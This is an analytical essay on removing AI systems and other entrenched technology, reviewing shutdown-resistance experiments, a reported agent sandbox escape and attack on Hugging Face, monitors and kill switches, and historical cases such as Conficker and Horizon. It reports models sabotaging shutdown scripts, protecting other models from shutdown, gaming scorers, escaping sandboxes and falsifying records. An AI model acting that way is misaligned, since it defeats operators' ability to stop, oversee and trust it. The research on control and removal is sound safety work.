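Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) addresses both difficulties. It cites users who value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and tests in which some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Its other reasons for the policy are that researchers can still learn from old models and, most speculatively, that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

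Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of later models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview models about their development and use when it retires them, and record any preferences they express about future models. It does not promise to act on those preferences. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave generally neutral answers about its retirement and asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a page of guidance for users changing models.

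According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process when Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026. Paying users could still choose it afterwards. The Decoder reports that Anthropic made this exception partly because the model was popular, and that it has made no similar promise for later models. Here too, a model's popularity helped to keep it available, but this time the supplier decided in advance to allow it.

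Keeping a retired system's weights makes the retirement easier to reverse, which may make people more willing to attempt one. It is less clear that this would reduce the system's resistance, and Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, doubts that it is a good way to prevent shutdown-avoiding behaviour. If the argument from goals is right, a promise to preserve its weights gives a robot that wants to fetch coffee little reason to accept shutdown, because it can't fetch coffee while they are in storage. The promise could matter more to a system that acts to preserve the weights themselves.

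Stored weights do little for users unless somebody runs them. Anthropic says it can't keep every old model available indefinitely, because the cost and complexity of doing so grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

### Two manageable difficulties that add up

Even if neither difficulty makes the other worse, the two together can keep a system in place when neither would alone. H is again 2 and N is 12.

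| | p | D | E | Harm prevented | Price | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly dependence | 1 | 10 | 0 | 24 | 10 | Remove |
| Mainly resistance | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 4 | Remove |
| Both | 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 12 | 13 | Keep |

The system's resistance halves the harm that an attempt to remove it can be expected to prevent, and society's dependence on the system then makes the attempt too disruptive to be worthwhile. Someone who studied resistance and dependence separately would conclude that neither was a serious obstacle.

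The last result is close, and it depends on counting all of D even if the attempt fails. That is reasonable if the hospital has to move its work off the system before trying to stop it. If people lose D only when the attempt succeeds, the expected loss falls to 0.5 × 10 + 3 = 8, and removal is worthwhile. But if D is 20, the system in the combined case stays in place either way, because the expected loss is 23 or 13 and the expected benefit is only 12. Dependence alone would still not prevent removal, because the benefit would be 24 and the loss 20.

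### Does the distinction still matter?

Even if dependence and resistance can cause each other, it is still useful to separate them because they can need different treatment. Similarly, an infection can raise a diabetic's blood sugar, and high blood sugar can make the infection worse, but the patient may need antibiotics for the infection and insulin for the blood sugar.

In the combined case, both tests identify a cause. If the system accepted removal, the comparison would be 24 against 10, and if users had a free and equal substitute, it would be 12 against 3. Either change would be enough, so the hospital can start with whichever is cheaper or quicker. To choose, it needs to know which number each remedy changes. A fallback reduces D, while better control over the system's copies and passwords raises p. When the system is spreading, speed matters more, and the hospital may do better to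 cut off the system's access before the clerks finish their training.

The objection is strongest when one feature causes both difficulties. Users valued GPT-4o partly for its warmth, which may also have made them less willing to let the model go. Even then, the two difficulties have different remedies. OpenAI could reduce users' loss by making later models warmer, as it said it had done with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But it would have to change a model's own behaviour to stop it from telling a user that its successor doesn't love him.

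## Do AI systems resist removal in fact?

The four views first disagree about whether resistance already lowers p, the chance that an attempt to stop an AI system succeeds.

People cite three different things as evidence of resistance: a model interferes with its own shutdown in a test, an agent acts outside the scope its operators allowed, or a system keeps running despite an operator's determined efforts to stop it. Removal fails only in the third case. Operators can still remove a system that has done either of the first two, just as an employer can escort out an employee who ignored a request to go home or read files without permission.

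### Palisade's experiments

Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown test (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, 2025). Each model had a set of simple maths problems to solve. Partway through, it received a message that its computer would shut down. The model could change the short program that would carry out the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs.

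The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given this instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without it.

Some readers objected that the models had conflicting orders, since a model that shut down couldn't finish the problems. Schlatter and colleagues therefore told the models to allow the shutdown even if they had not finished. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of runs. Resistance became more common when the researchers warned the model that it would never run again, or when they moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions and which OpenAI trains its models to prioritize.

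Palisade later tested thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instruction about it. A request to comply cut the rate to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the request explicitly applied even if the shutdown interrupted a task. Its rate fell to 2% when the request took priority over "literally any other instruction".

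Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure, reporting that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The two accounts may differ because the instructions were in different places. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, and the models in Palisade's first round resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt. If so, the position of an instruction can affect resistance as much as its wording does.

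### Google DeepMind's reply

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models didn't know which order to follow. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt Palisade's test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under their standard, which was stricter than Palisade's, the model passed only if it responded to the warning by immediately requesting the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Even saving its answers first counted as a failure.

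| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| To comply if a shutdown message came | 84% |
| That complying came before all other instructions, and how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

Part of the improvement came from explaining how to comply, because Gemini sometimes did nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

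The DeepMind researchers concluded that the test offers little evidence of a survival drive, and Gemini's written reasoning supports their conclusion. In 89% of the cases where Gemini reasoned that it should comply but still did not, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and they agreed that the models were largely trying to finish the task. But they had found that giving shutdown top priority did not stop every model from resisting. They added that someone who tries enough prompts can find one that removes almost any behaviour, whereas they had found resistance in about the second set-up they tried.

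The two groups therefore disagree less than the headlines suggested. A model that disables a script so it can finish its maths problems is acting like the coffee robot, and it doesn't need a wish to survive to do so. If a system keeps running because it misunderstood an order to stop, the operator still has a system that hasn't stopped. But the cause affects the remedy, because a misunderstanding may be fixed with a clearer instruction, which takes almost no effort.

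A reader of Palisade's post tried such a remedy. He told the models that the exercise was a scored task and that they would earn their points by shutting down once the warning came. Shutdown avoidance fell to 0 of 100 runs in o3 and o4-mini and 1 of 100 in codex-mini. It stayed at 2 or fewer when he added a warning, much like Palisade's, that the model would never run again. These results fit the explanation that the models avoid shutdown to complete their current task much better than the explanation that they do so to survive.

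A model that never resists in 1,000 runs may still resist occasionally. If it resisted once in every 400 runs on average, it would have about a one in twelve chance of completing 1,000 runs without resisting. The DeepMind researchers accept that a larger sample might contain some resistance. Thorstad, by contrast, questions how much the observed resistance matters. He points out that nobody would have been harmed if the models had finished their maths, and that most of the resistance despite clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

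Ambiguity may not explain every result of this kind. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which seven models had a task that would lead to another AI model's shutdown, and all seven acted to protect it. It reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of friendly dealings. One of the researchers said that the prompts did not stress the importance of finishing the task. This matters because a Google DeepMind team had found that scheming for self-preservation almost vanished without such language. But the situations were staged, and the results bear on removal mainly where one AI system can control whether another keeps running.

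### What newer models do

A test published in October 2026 comes closer to ordinary work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), took recordings of AI agents doing programming and other computer tasks, cut them off at various points, and inserted an order to stop. The agent could comply, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to find out whether the order came from its trusted operator. The researchers tested seven models with six kinds of order at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests.

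The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on a set of software repairs, 3.6% of those based on command-line tasks, and 1.4% of those based on sessions with real developers. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.4%.

The signature check mattered a great deal. Biyani and colleagues also ran the command-line tests without it. In another test, they hid false orders to stop in files and data that the agents read, so an agent that stopped was making a mistake.

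| Model | Ignored a genuine order, with signature check | Ignored a genuine order, without it | Obeyed a false order, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

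Without the check, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine orders but obeyed only one of the false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost all orders, whoever sent them. Some of what looks like resistance is therefore reasonable caution about unverified orders. An operator can reduce it by giving the agent a way to recognise who is entitled to stop it.

Suspicion that the order was fake doesn't explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures, or just under 1% of all tests, came after the agent had confirmed that the order was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified an order and then postponed its shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

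These rates can't be compared directly with Palisade's, because Palisade measured whether a model would sabotage a shutdown, while Biyani and colleagues mainly recorded whether the agent agreed to stop. In the tests based on benchmark tasks, most of the agents that failed simply proposed the next step of their work. Grok 4.6's low rate therefore doesn't establish that its developer has fixed the behaviour Palisade saw in Grok 4.

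BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication of Palisade's test, proposes a useful next experiment that would keep the instructions clear, raise the stakes or change the shutdown mechanism, and see whether resistance returns. If capable models sabotaged their shutdown after a verified, unambiguous order, DeepMind's explanation would no longer be enough. If models kept complying as they became more capable, operators could treat the problem largely as one of writing and authenticating orders.

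### Agents outside their permitted scope

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are computers isolated from other systems, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Agents broke out of the sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made. About 700 of them joined the attack.

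Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for another way to get a passing score. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, while others refused. Some risked failing their own task to gain information for the group.

The agents were therefore pursuing a score, not trying to avoid shutdown. The incident is still relevant to removal because some agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of what they had done. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false entries, all small in scale. The agents meant to deceive the scorer, but a false record could also mislead the people deciding whether to stop a run.

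This happened with a research model in an internal test, so we can't infer from it how often a released product would do the same. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a later test when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, but OpenAI made that measurement itself. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts.

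To find out why the agents behaved this way, researchers would need more than transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of future cases to be able to rerun the models in similar situations, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples. They could also remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, the developer has a cause it can correct. Behaviour that returns under many kinds of training is more likely to be a general tendency of capable agents.

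### How long it took to notice and to stop

METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of how the agents were stopped comes mostly from OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report describes several occasions when staff could have intervened.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Did not halt the activity | Agents went on communicating |
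| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which they traced to a test | Advised that the run need not stop | Agents overloaded a shared software service on 4 July |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of that service | Took it offline, then resumed testing on 7 July | Agents had a new message board by 8 July |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests, and blocked them entirely on 20 July | OpenAI reported all work with the model family shut down by 23 July, but found another version running and stopped it on 29 July |

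Agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI began stopping them within about a day of deciding to act, though finding the last version took ten days. Most of the delay was therefore in noticing the problem and understanding how serious it was. In the removal rule, p was high, but the rule only applies once somebody considers a removal, and by then the agents had already done much of the harm.

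Two other things helped end the attack. Perez points out that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from, so a target can sometimes cut off an agent without controlling the model. Many of the agents' runs had also ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alert, for reasons METR couldn't determine.

The repair of early July failed after OpenAI itself restarted the tests and new agents found a way round it, so the failure is weaker evidence of resistance than it may seem. Some of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old message board existed. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with the help of material that earlier agents had left in storage. So even if an operator stops every agent, what they leave behind can help later ones. To clean up, staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts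 and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it meant to release. On 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. The pause is weak evidence about resistance, because a model can't interfere with a training run that nobody has started. It is better evidence about dependence, because OpenAI reports significant costs and delays to its research, which it accepted for at least some weeks.

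Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means for agents and physical harms, and the legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms. Two language models classified the incidents, so the percentage is approximate, but it suggests that people fail to attempt removal much more often than they attempt it and fail.

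### Emergency brakes

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that developers are therefore also building ways to stop agents quickly, though none is a single off switch.

OpenAI now uses an AI monitor that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous actions. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they should pause if they are unsure. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

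Thirty minutes is still a long time for a group of agents, even though it is much shorter than 54 days. METR counted 1,188 messages from 53 agents in the first three hours of the main message board, or about 200 every half hour. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. That would be faster, but each false alarm would cause a business that relied on the agents some of the losses of a removal, with no benefit.

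A brake also depends on the monitoring that triggers it. Anthropic tested its monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time, 12 only sometimes, and 20 never. Running the same monitor repeatedly would help catch the 12 but not the 20.

Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch lets an operator halt anything from a single request to a company's whole account, and then blocks the passwords and other credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says this works even if the agent tries to evade it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, proposed a more drastic measure, in which AI chips would run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would stop whatever was running on them. Countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all of the most advanced ones.

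### Staying in operation against a determined operator

No system in the experiments or incidents described here kept running after its operator had tried everything to stop it. Palisade's models could disable a script, but the researchers still controlled the experiment. OpenAI's agents got into other companies' computers, but OpenAI's timeline of 16 key events includes no theft of the model's weights, so OpenAI could stop the agents by shutting down the model.

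To outlast its operator, an agent would need to replicate and adapt on its own. Schlatter and colleagues cite a May 2025 evaluation of parts of this ability. Agents could start up rented cloud computers, write self-spreading programs, and copy weights protected by simple security, but they could not reliably set up a robust, lasting deployment.

Completing separate steps in a test is easier than surviving in real conditions, where cloud companies suspend accounts and victims look for intruders. But the evaluation is old by AI standards. In July 2026, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator access to part of its systems, so tests with simple security now understate what agents can overcome.

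A removal drill would test an AI agent's disputed ability to survive removal. Researchers could give a capable agent a long task and many computers on a closed network, and let it learn that a shutdown was coming. An operator with full authority, but no list of where the agent was running, would then try to remove it. A month later, independent inspectors would look for anything still active or able to restart.

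If operators completely removed each new generation of models, the claim that resistance is the main obstacle to removal would be much weaker, at least for models whose weights the developer still controls. One well-documented case of a system coming back after its operator had used every available means to remove it would settle the question in favour of that claim.

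## What older infrastructure and software show

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because it still controlled the models they ran on. Nobody had that kind of control over the Conficker worm, which still infected nearly a million machines six years after it appeared.

Conficker is one of five older cases in which people struggled to remove a technology. The others are The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum network; Horizon, the accounting system of the UK Post Office; telephone equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei; and old programs in the language COBOL. These cases are well known because removal was hard, so they can't show how often removal is hard. Companies replace accounting systems every year without anybody writing about it. But the two tests apply to each case, and each has a record of what people tried.

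### Conficker

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows that let one computer run code on another without the second computer's user doing anything. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, records that the Conficker worm, which exploited the flaw, appeared four weeks later. In January 2009, about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

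To send instructions to the infected machines, the worm's author had every machine generate the same list of 250 internet addresses each day and try to contact them. The author could reach the machines by registering any one of these addresses, so the defenders had to block all 250 every day. The Conficker Working Group, the volunteer coalition that Perez describes, registered or blocked the addresses before the author could use them. The author kept responding with new versions of the worm.

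| Version | First seen | What the author added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | The list of 250 addresses a day |
| B | 29 December 2008 | Spreading through USB sticks and weak passwords; disabling antivirus programs |
| B++ | February 2009 | A way to update machines without using the addresses |
| C | Late February 2009 | 50,000 addresses a day from April; updates passed between infected machines; blocking of websites that offered help |
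| E | 7 April 2009 | Installing a fake antivirus program that asked users for money |

Under version C, each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, so securing a single address would let the malware's author reach about 1% of the machines that day. Those machines could then pass the update to others, so the defenders could make almost no mistakes. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that they made small errors twice in March 2009, and that the malware's author used these errors to update part of the network. The Rendon Group estimates that nearly a million computers moved to version C.

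The coalition still cut the author off from most of the machines. Its members considered this their biggest success and not cleaning the machines their biggest failure.

Asghari and colleagues measured how quickly infected machines were cleaned. The defenders had pointed the blocked addresses at their own servers, so they could record the infected machines that contacted those servers each day from February 2009 to September 2014. In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year, a rate at which clearing 99% of them takes about ten years. Because the worm's author had abandoned it early on, this decline mostly reflects cleaning rather than a contest with an attacker.

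Some countries had national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers remove the worm. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up faster. Only a few countries had such centres, so the comparison could have missed a small effect. The providers may also have decided that contacting customers wasn't worth the expense because nobody controlled the worm. Two North American providers that did contact customers said some ignored repeated warnings and others soon had infected machines again.

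Automatic updates probably mattered more. Infections peaked much higher in countries where unlicensed software was common, and people with unlicensed Windows often turned updates off because they feared losing their copy. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the versions it mainly infected, so some of its decline may have come from people throwing old computers away.

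In Infosecurity Magazine's *Thoughts from a security researcher on Conficker*, Patrick Runald, who took part in several clean-ups, recalls that the best way for an organisation to clear its network was to turn it off completely and clean one machine at a time, because a USB stick or shared folder could otherwise restart the infection. People depended on the infected computers, though not on Conficker itself. When the worm infected Greater Manchester Police's computers in early 2010, the force disconnected from the national police computer for three days, and its officers had to ask other forces to check vehicles and people for them. In the removal rule, this disruption counts towards E, the loss from forcing the stop.

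By both tests, Conficker was hard to remove because it resisted removal. A free substitute would have changed nothing, because the computers' owners got nothing from the worm. Without that resistance, it could have been gone within weeks, since most infected machines were already contacting the defenders' servers. The defenders couldn't reply with an order to uninstall, because the worm's author had used encryption to stop anyone else from taking over the machines.

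It doesn't explain all six years, though. Free removal tools had long existed by 2014, and many owners didn't know about the infection or didn't care. They had little reason to care about a worm that no longer did much, but their machines remained open to other attacks. Asghari and colleagues found that about 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous program, also had Conficker. Criminals can also start using an infected machine again. Securelist's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) describes a worm that is delivering new malware even though police seized its infrastructure in 2019.

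Conficker itself hasn't disappeared either. CyberScoop (2017) reported that the security company Trend Micro counted 2,564,618 infections in 2017 and blamed old systems that no longer receive security updates. This count doesn't show that the worm had grown since 2014, because it covers infections over a period, whereas Asghari and colleagues estimated how many machines had the worm at one time.

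No reliable total exists for the damage the worm caused. Version E's fake antivirus program, which sold for $50 to $100, was part of a $72 million fraud, and the infection of Manchester City Council's computers caused an estimated £1.5 million of disruption. The owners of the machines bore most of the loss, and volunteers did much of the work to contain the worm.

### The DAO

Ethereum is a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments and runs programs. Nobody can change a program published there unless its author provided a way to do so. The DAO was a venture fund that held its money in such a program and let its investors vote on how to spend it. In the spring of 2016, it raised about $150 million in ether, the network's currency.

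The program had a simple flaw. When an investor withdrew money, it sent the ether first and reduced the investor's balance afterwards. If someone with a balance of 10 withdraws 10, and the receiving account is itself a program, that account can request another 10 as soon as the first payment arrives. The balance is still 10, so The DAO pays again, and this can repeat many times before The DAO reduces the balance. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used this method to take about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund, then worth about $50 million.

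Anyone could watch the theft, but nobody could switch The DAO off. Volunteers used the same flaw as the attacker to move most of the remaining ether to safety. Luckily, The DAO's rules also kept the attacker from spending the stolen ether for several weeks.

Ethereum's developers first proposed that the network refuse transactions involving the stolen ether. They dropped the idea after researchers found that attackers could exploit it to clog the network, and then proposed changing the shared record instead. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most of the network's operators adopted new software that moved the ether into a program from which investors could claim refunds.

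A minority refused because they believed nobody should rewrite a record that followed the rules. They kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed and The DAO's program still exists, so the removal is complete only for people who accepted the new rules.

The program was hard to stop because its founders could not halt it. This was a case of resistance, although the program, like published weights, did nothing to defend itself. Dependence wasn't the cause, since a substitute fund would not have returned the stolen ether. The founders had a reason to leave out a master switch, because whoever held it could also have interfered with the investors' money.

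Changing the network's rules meant asking everyone who used Ethereum to accept new software for the sake of one fund. D was close to zero, but E was large and fell partly on people who had never invested in The DAO. The remedy worked once, when the network was about a year old. In November 2017, a user accidentally froze more than 500,000 ether by disabling a shared program that many digital wallets relied on. Ethereum's users declined a proposal to repeat the remedy, and the ether stayed frozen.

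### Horizon

The Post Office's management wants to stop using Horizon, and could do so by letting a contract run out. Horizon, which the Japanese company Fujitsu runs, does the accounts in Post Office branches. Faults in the software made it look as though money was missing. Courts wrongly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, and some went to prison. Many others made up the supposed shortfalls from their own savings.

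Faults in the Post Office's Horizon IT system have been public since 2009, when the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters. In 2019, the High Court ruled that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects", as The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year* recounts. Branches were still using versions of Horizon in 2026.

The Post Office began its first attempt at a replacement, an in-house system called NBIT, in about 2021. NBIT missed its target of March 2025, and the Post Office abandoned it because of its cost and complexity. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* describes the new plan, which has a budget of £492 million. One supplier will get £322.8 million to run the existing services and move them out of Fujitsu's data centres, and another will get £169.2 million to supply new software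 for the branches.

The Post Office still needed Fujitsu's Horizon software. The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software* reports an extension that runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027, and The London Economic puts the cost at £47 million. A government spokesperson blamed "past under-investment, which can't be rectified overnight".

In 2026, the Post Office chose Accenture to take over from Fujitsu and chose One View Commerce, an American company, to supply the new software, according to LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*. But Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reported on 30 June that the contract for the branch software was still unsigned. The Post Office's chief technology officer expected Fujitsu to leave 8 to 12 months after both contracts were signed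 and Horizon to be gone by 2030, according to شبكة الطيف الإخبارية's *تم طرد فوجيتسو أخيرًا من مكتب البريد في صفقات استبدال Horizon*, an Arabic article based on Computer Weekly's reporting. Even if the Post Office had signed in early July, Fujitsu would have left between March and July 2027, so the current extension leaves almost no room for delay.

Under the plan, Accenture will first take over running Horizon, so the Post Office can get rid of Fujitsu as the supplier some years before it gets rid of the system. Even that step depends on Fujitsu's cooperation, because Accenture needs the company's knowledge, working methods and key staff.

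Horizon is an example of dependence on a particular product. If the Post Office had an equally good system, free and already installed in every branch, it could drop Horizon at once. Making Horizon follow instructions more reliably would not make it easier to remove.

The sub-postmasters bore the loss first, and then taxpayers did. Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses* reports that taxpayers have funded over £1.5 billion in compensation, with more to come. The Post Office also spent £100 million defending itself against the sub-postmasters' lawsuit in 2018 and 2019. Fujitsu, which has received contracts worth £2.44 billion since 1999, had paid nothing towards the compensation. For years, the organisations that could have replaced Horizon bore little of the harm it caused, so they had little incentive to replace it.

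Removing Horizon now can't undo past harm, so the £1.5 billion isn't a reason to remove it quickly. Much of the damage came from treating the system's figures as proof of theft, and the wrongful convictions date from 1999 to 2015. When the Post Office stopped prosecuting people on that evidence, it reduced H, the monthly harm of keeping the system, long before it could do without the software. If removing a system will take years, changing how its output is used can be the fastest way to protect people.

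### Huawei's telephone equipment

A government can also order the removal of technology that works well, as the Pentagon later did with Claude. American and British officials feared that China could use Huawei's equipment for spying or sabotage, which Huawei denied.

In January 2020, the British government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the country's 5G mobile networks. In May, the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for its products. In July, the government told telephone companies not to buy Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and to remove all of it by the end of 2027. It estimated that its decisions that year would delay 5G by two to three years and add as much as £2 billion in costs, which the companies had to pay.

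Britain's first 5G services were only about a year old, and Ericsson and Nokia sold comparable equipment. But early 5G equipment worked through the 4G equipment already on the masts, and phone companies had generally bought both from the same maker. To replace a new Huawei part, they often had to replace the older parts beside it, one mast at a time, without cutting off their customers. The head of BT, Britain's largest telephone company, said he would ideally want seven years for the work and that going much faster could cause outages.

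The government gave him roughly that long. It set earlier deadlines for the core, the central part of a network that all traffic passes through, and then moved the main one from January to December 2023. BT missed the later date too, although it had moved most of its traffic by then. The final deadline for 5G is still more than a year away.

In the United States, many of the affected companies were small, served rural areas and had chosen Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese supplier, because their equipment was cheap. Congress created a programme in March 2020 to pay for removing the equipment and later gave it $1.9 billion. In 2022, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, approved claims of about $4.98 billion, so the programme could pay only about 40 cents for each approved dollar. Companies were supposed to finish within a year of their first payment, but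 many needed extensions, and some warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, almost five years after creating the programme.

The British and American removals are both cases of dependence on a product. The masts had no behaviour that made removal harder, and free replacements that were already in place would have solved the problem. Money accounted for much of the difference between the two countries. British companies had a long deadline and paid for the work themselves, while many American companies had a short deadline and waited for funds.

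### COBOL

Many banks and public agencies still run programs written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The programs are often reliable, but they are hard to replace because they contain decades of rules about interest, tax or benefits, some of which nobody has written down anywhere else, and many of the programmers have retired. In April 2020, when unemployment claims surged, the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL.

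In 2006, Pennsylvania gave IBM a fixed-price contract worth about $110 million to replace its unemployment benefit system, which ran on a mainframe about 40 years old. The work fell years behind schedule, and in 2013 the state let the contract lapse after an outside review found serious problems. The state sued IBM in 2017, claiming it had paid nearly $170 million for a system it never received in full. IBM denied responsibility. Taxpayers bore the immediate loss, and claimants had to rely on the old system during the first year of the pandemic.

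The state succeeded on its second attempt. It gave a much smaller contract to a supplier that already sold unemployment software to other states, and switched to the new system in June 2021, 15 years after the first contract.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia took five years, from 2008 to 2013, to replace its core banking system. It used software from SAP and moved its accounts in stages, starting with term deposits, so a fault in one stage would not have stopped the whole bank. The project worked, and customers could see transactions almost immediately. But it cost more than A$1 billion, compared with an original budget of A$580 million.

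Both organisations therefore overran, but the bank could afford to keep going and expected to profit from the result. Pennsylvania had agreed a fixed price and had to justify further spending to taxpayers. Moving in stages probably helped the bank too, but two projects aren't enough to tell how much.

COBOL is another case of dependence on a product, but Pennsylvania's officials also depended on having some computer system, because they couldn't simply calculate benefits by hand while they waited for a replacement. When the replacement failed, they therefore kept the old system rather than go without one.

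### Is age the problem?

The five cases give only limited support to the common explanation that old technology causes such delays. Huawei's British 5G equipment was about a year old when the government ordered its removal, and the work will take more than seven years. The Commonwealth Bank took five years to replace a system that had been in use for decades. The DAO's program was less than two months old when the theft occurred, and nobody could stop it.

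Age may still matter indirectly. An old system has had more time to accumulate connections and undocumented rules, and its programmers are more likely to have left. If so, an organisation would learn more by counting the system's connections and finding out who still understands it than by checking when it was installed.

Integration, meaning the number and depth of a system's connections, fits the slow cases better than age does. Huawei's 5G equipment worked through 4G equipment, Horizon connected every branch to the Post Office's accounts, and the COBOL programs contained their owners' business rules. But all of the dependence cases involve deep integration, so there is no case without it for comparison. A fair test would need an old system with few connections. If its owner could replace it in a few months, that would greatly strengthen the case that integration matters more than age.

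The lack of a substitute explains only part of the delay. The Post Office and Pennsylvania both lost years trying to obtain custom systems before turning to existing products. But Huawei's rivals had equipment to sell from the beginning, and most of the work in that case was installing it.

The effect of certification is harder to judge, because none of the five cases depended on a safety certificate of the kind a medical device needs. The Post Office has to follow public procurement rules, and it extended the waiting period before signing its software contract three times, but this accounts for weeks or months of a delay that has lasted years. Certification might delay the replacement of the hospital's drug-ordering system far more.

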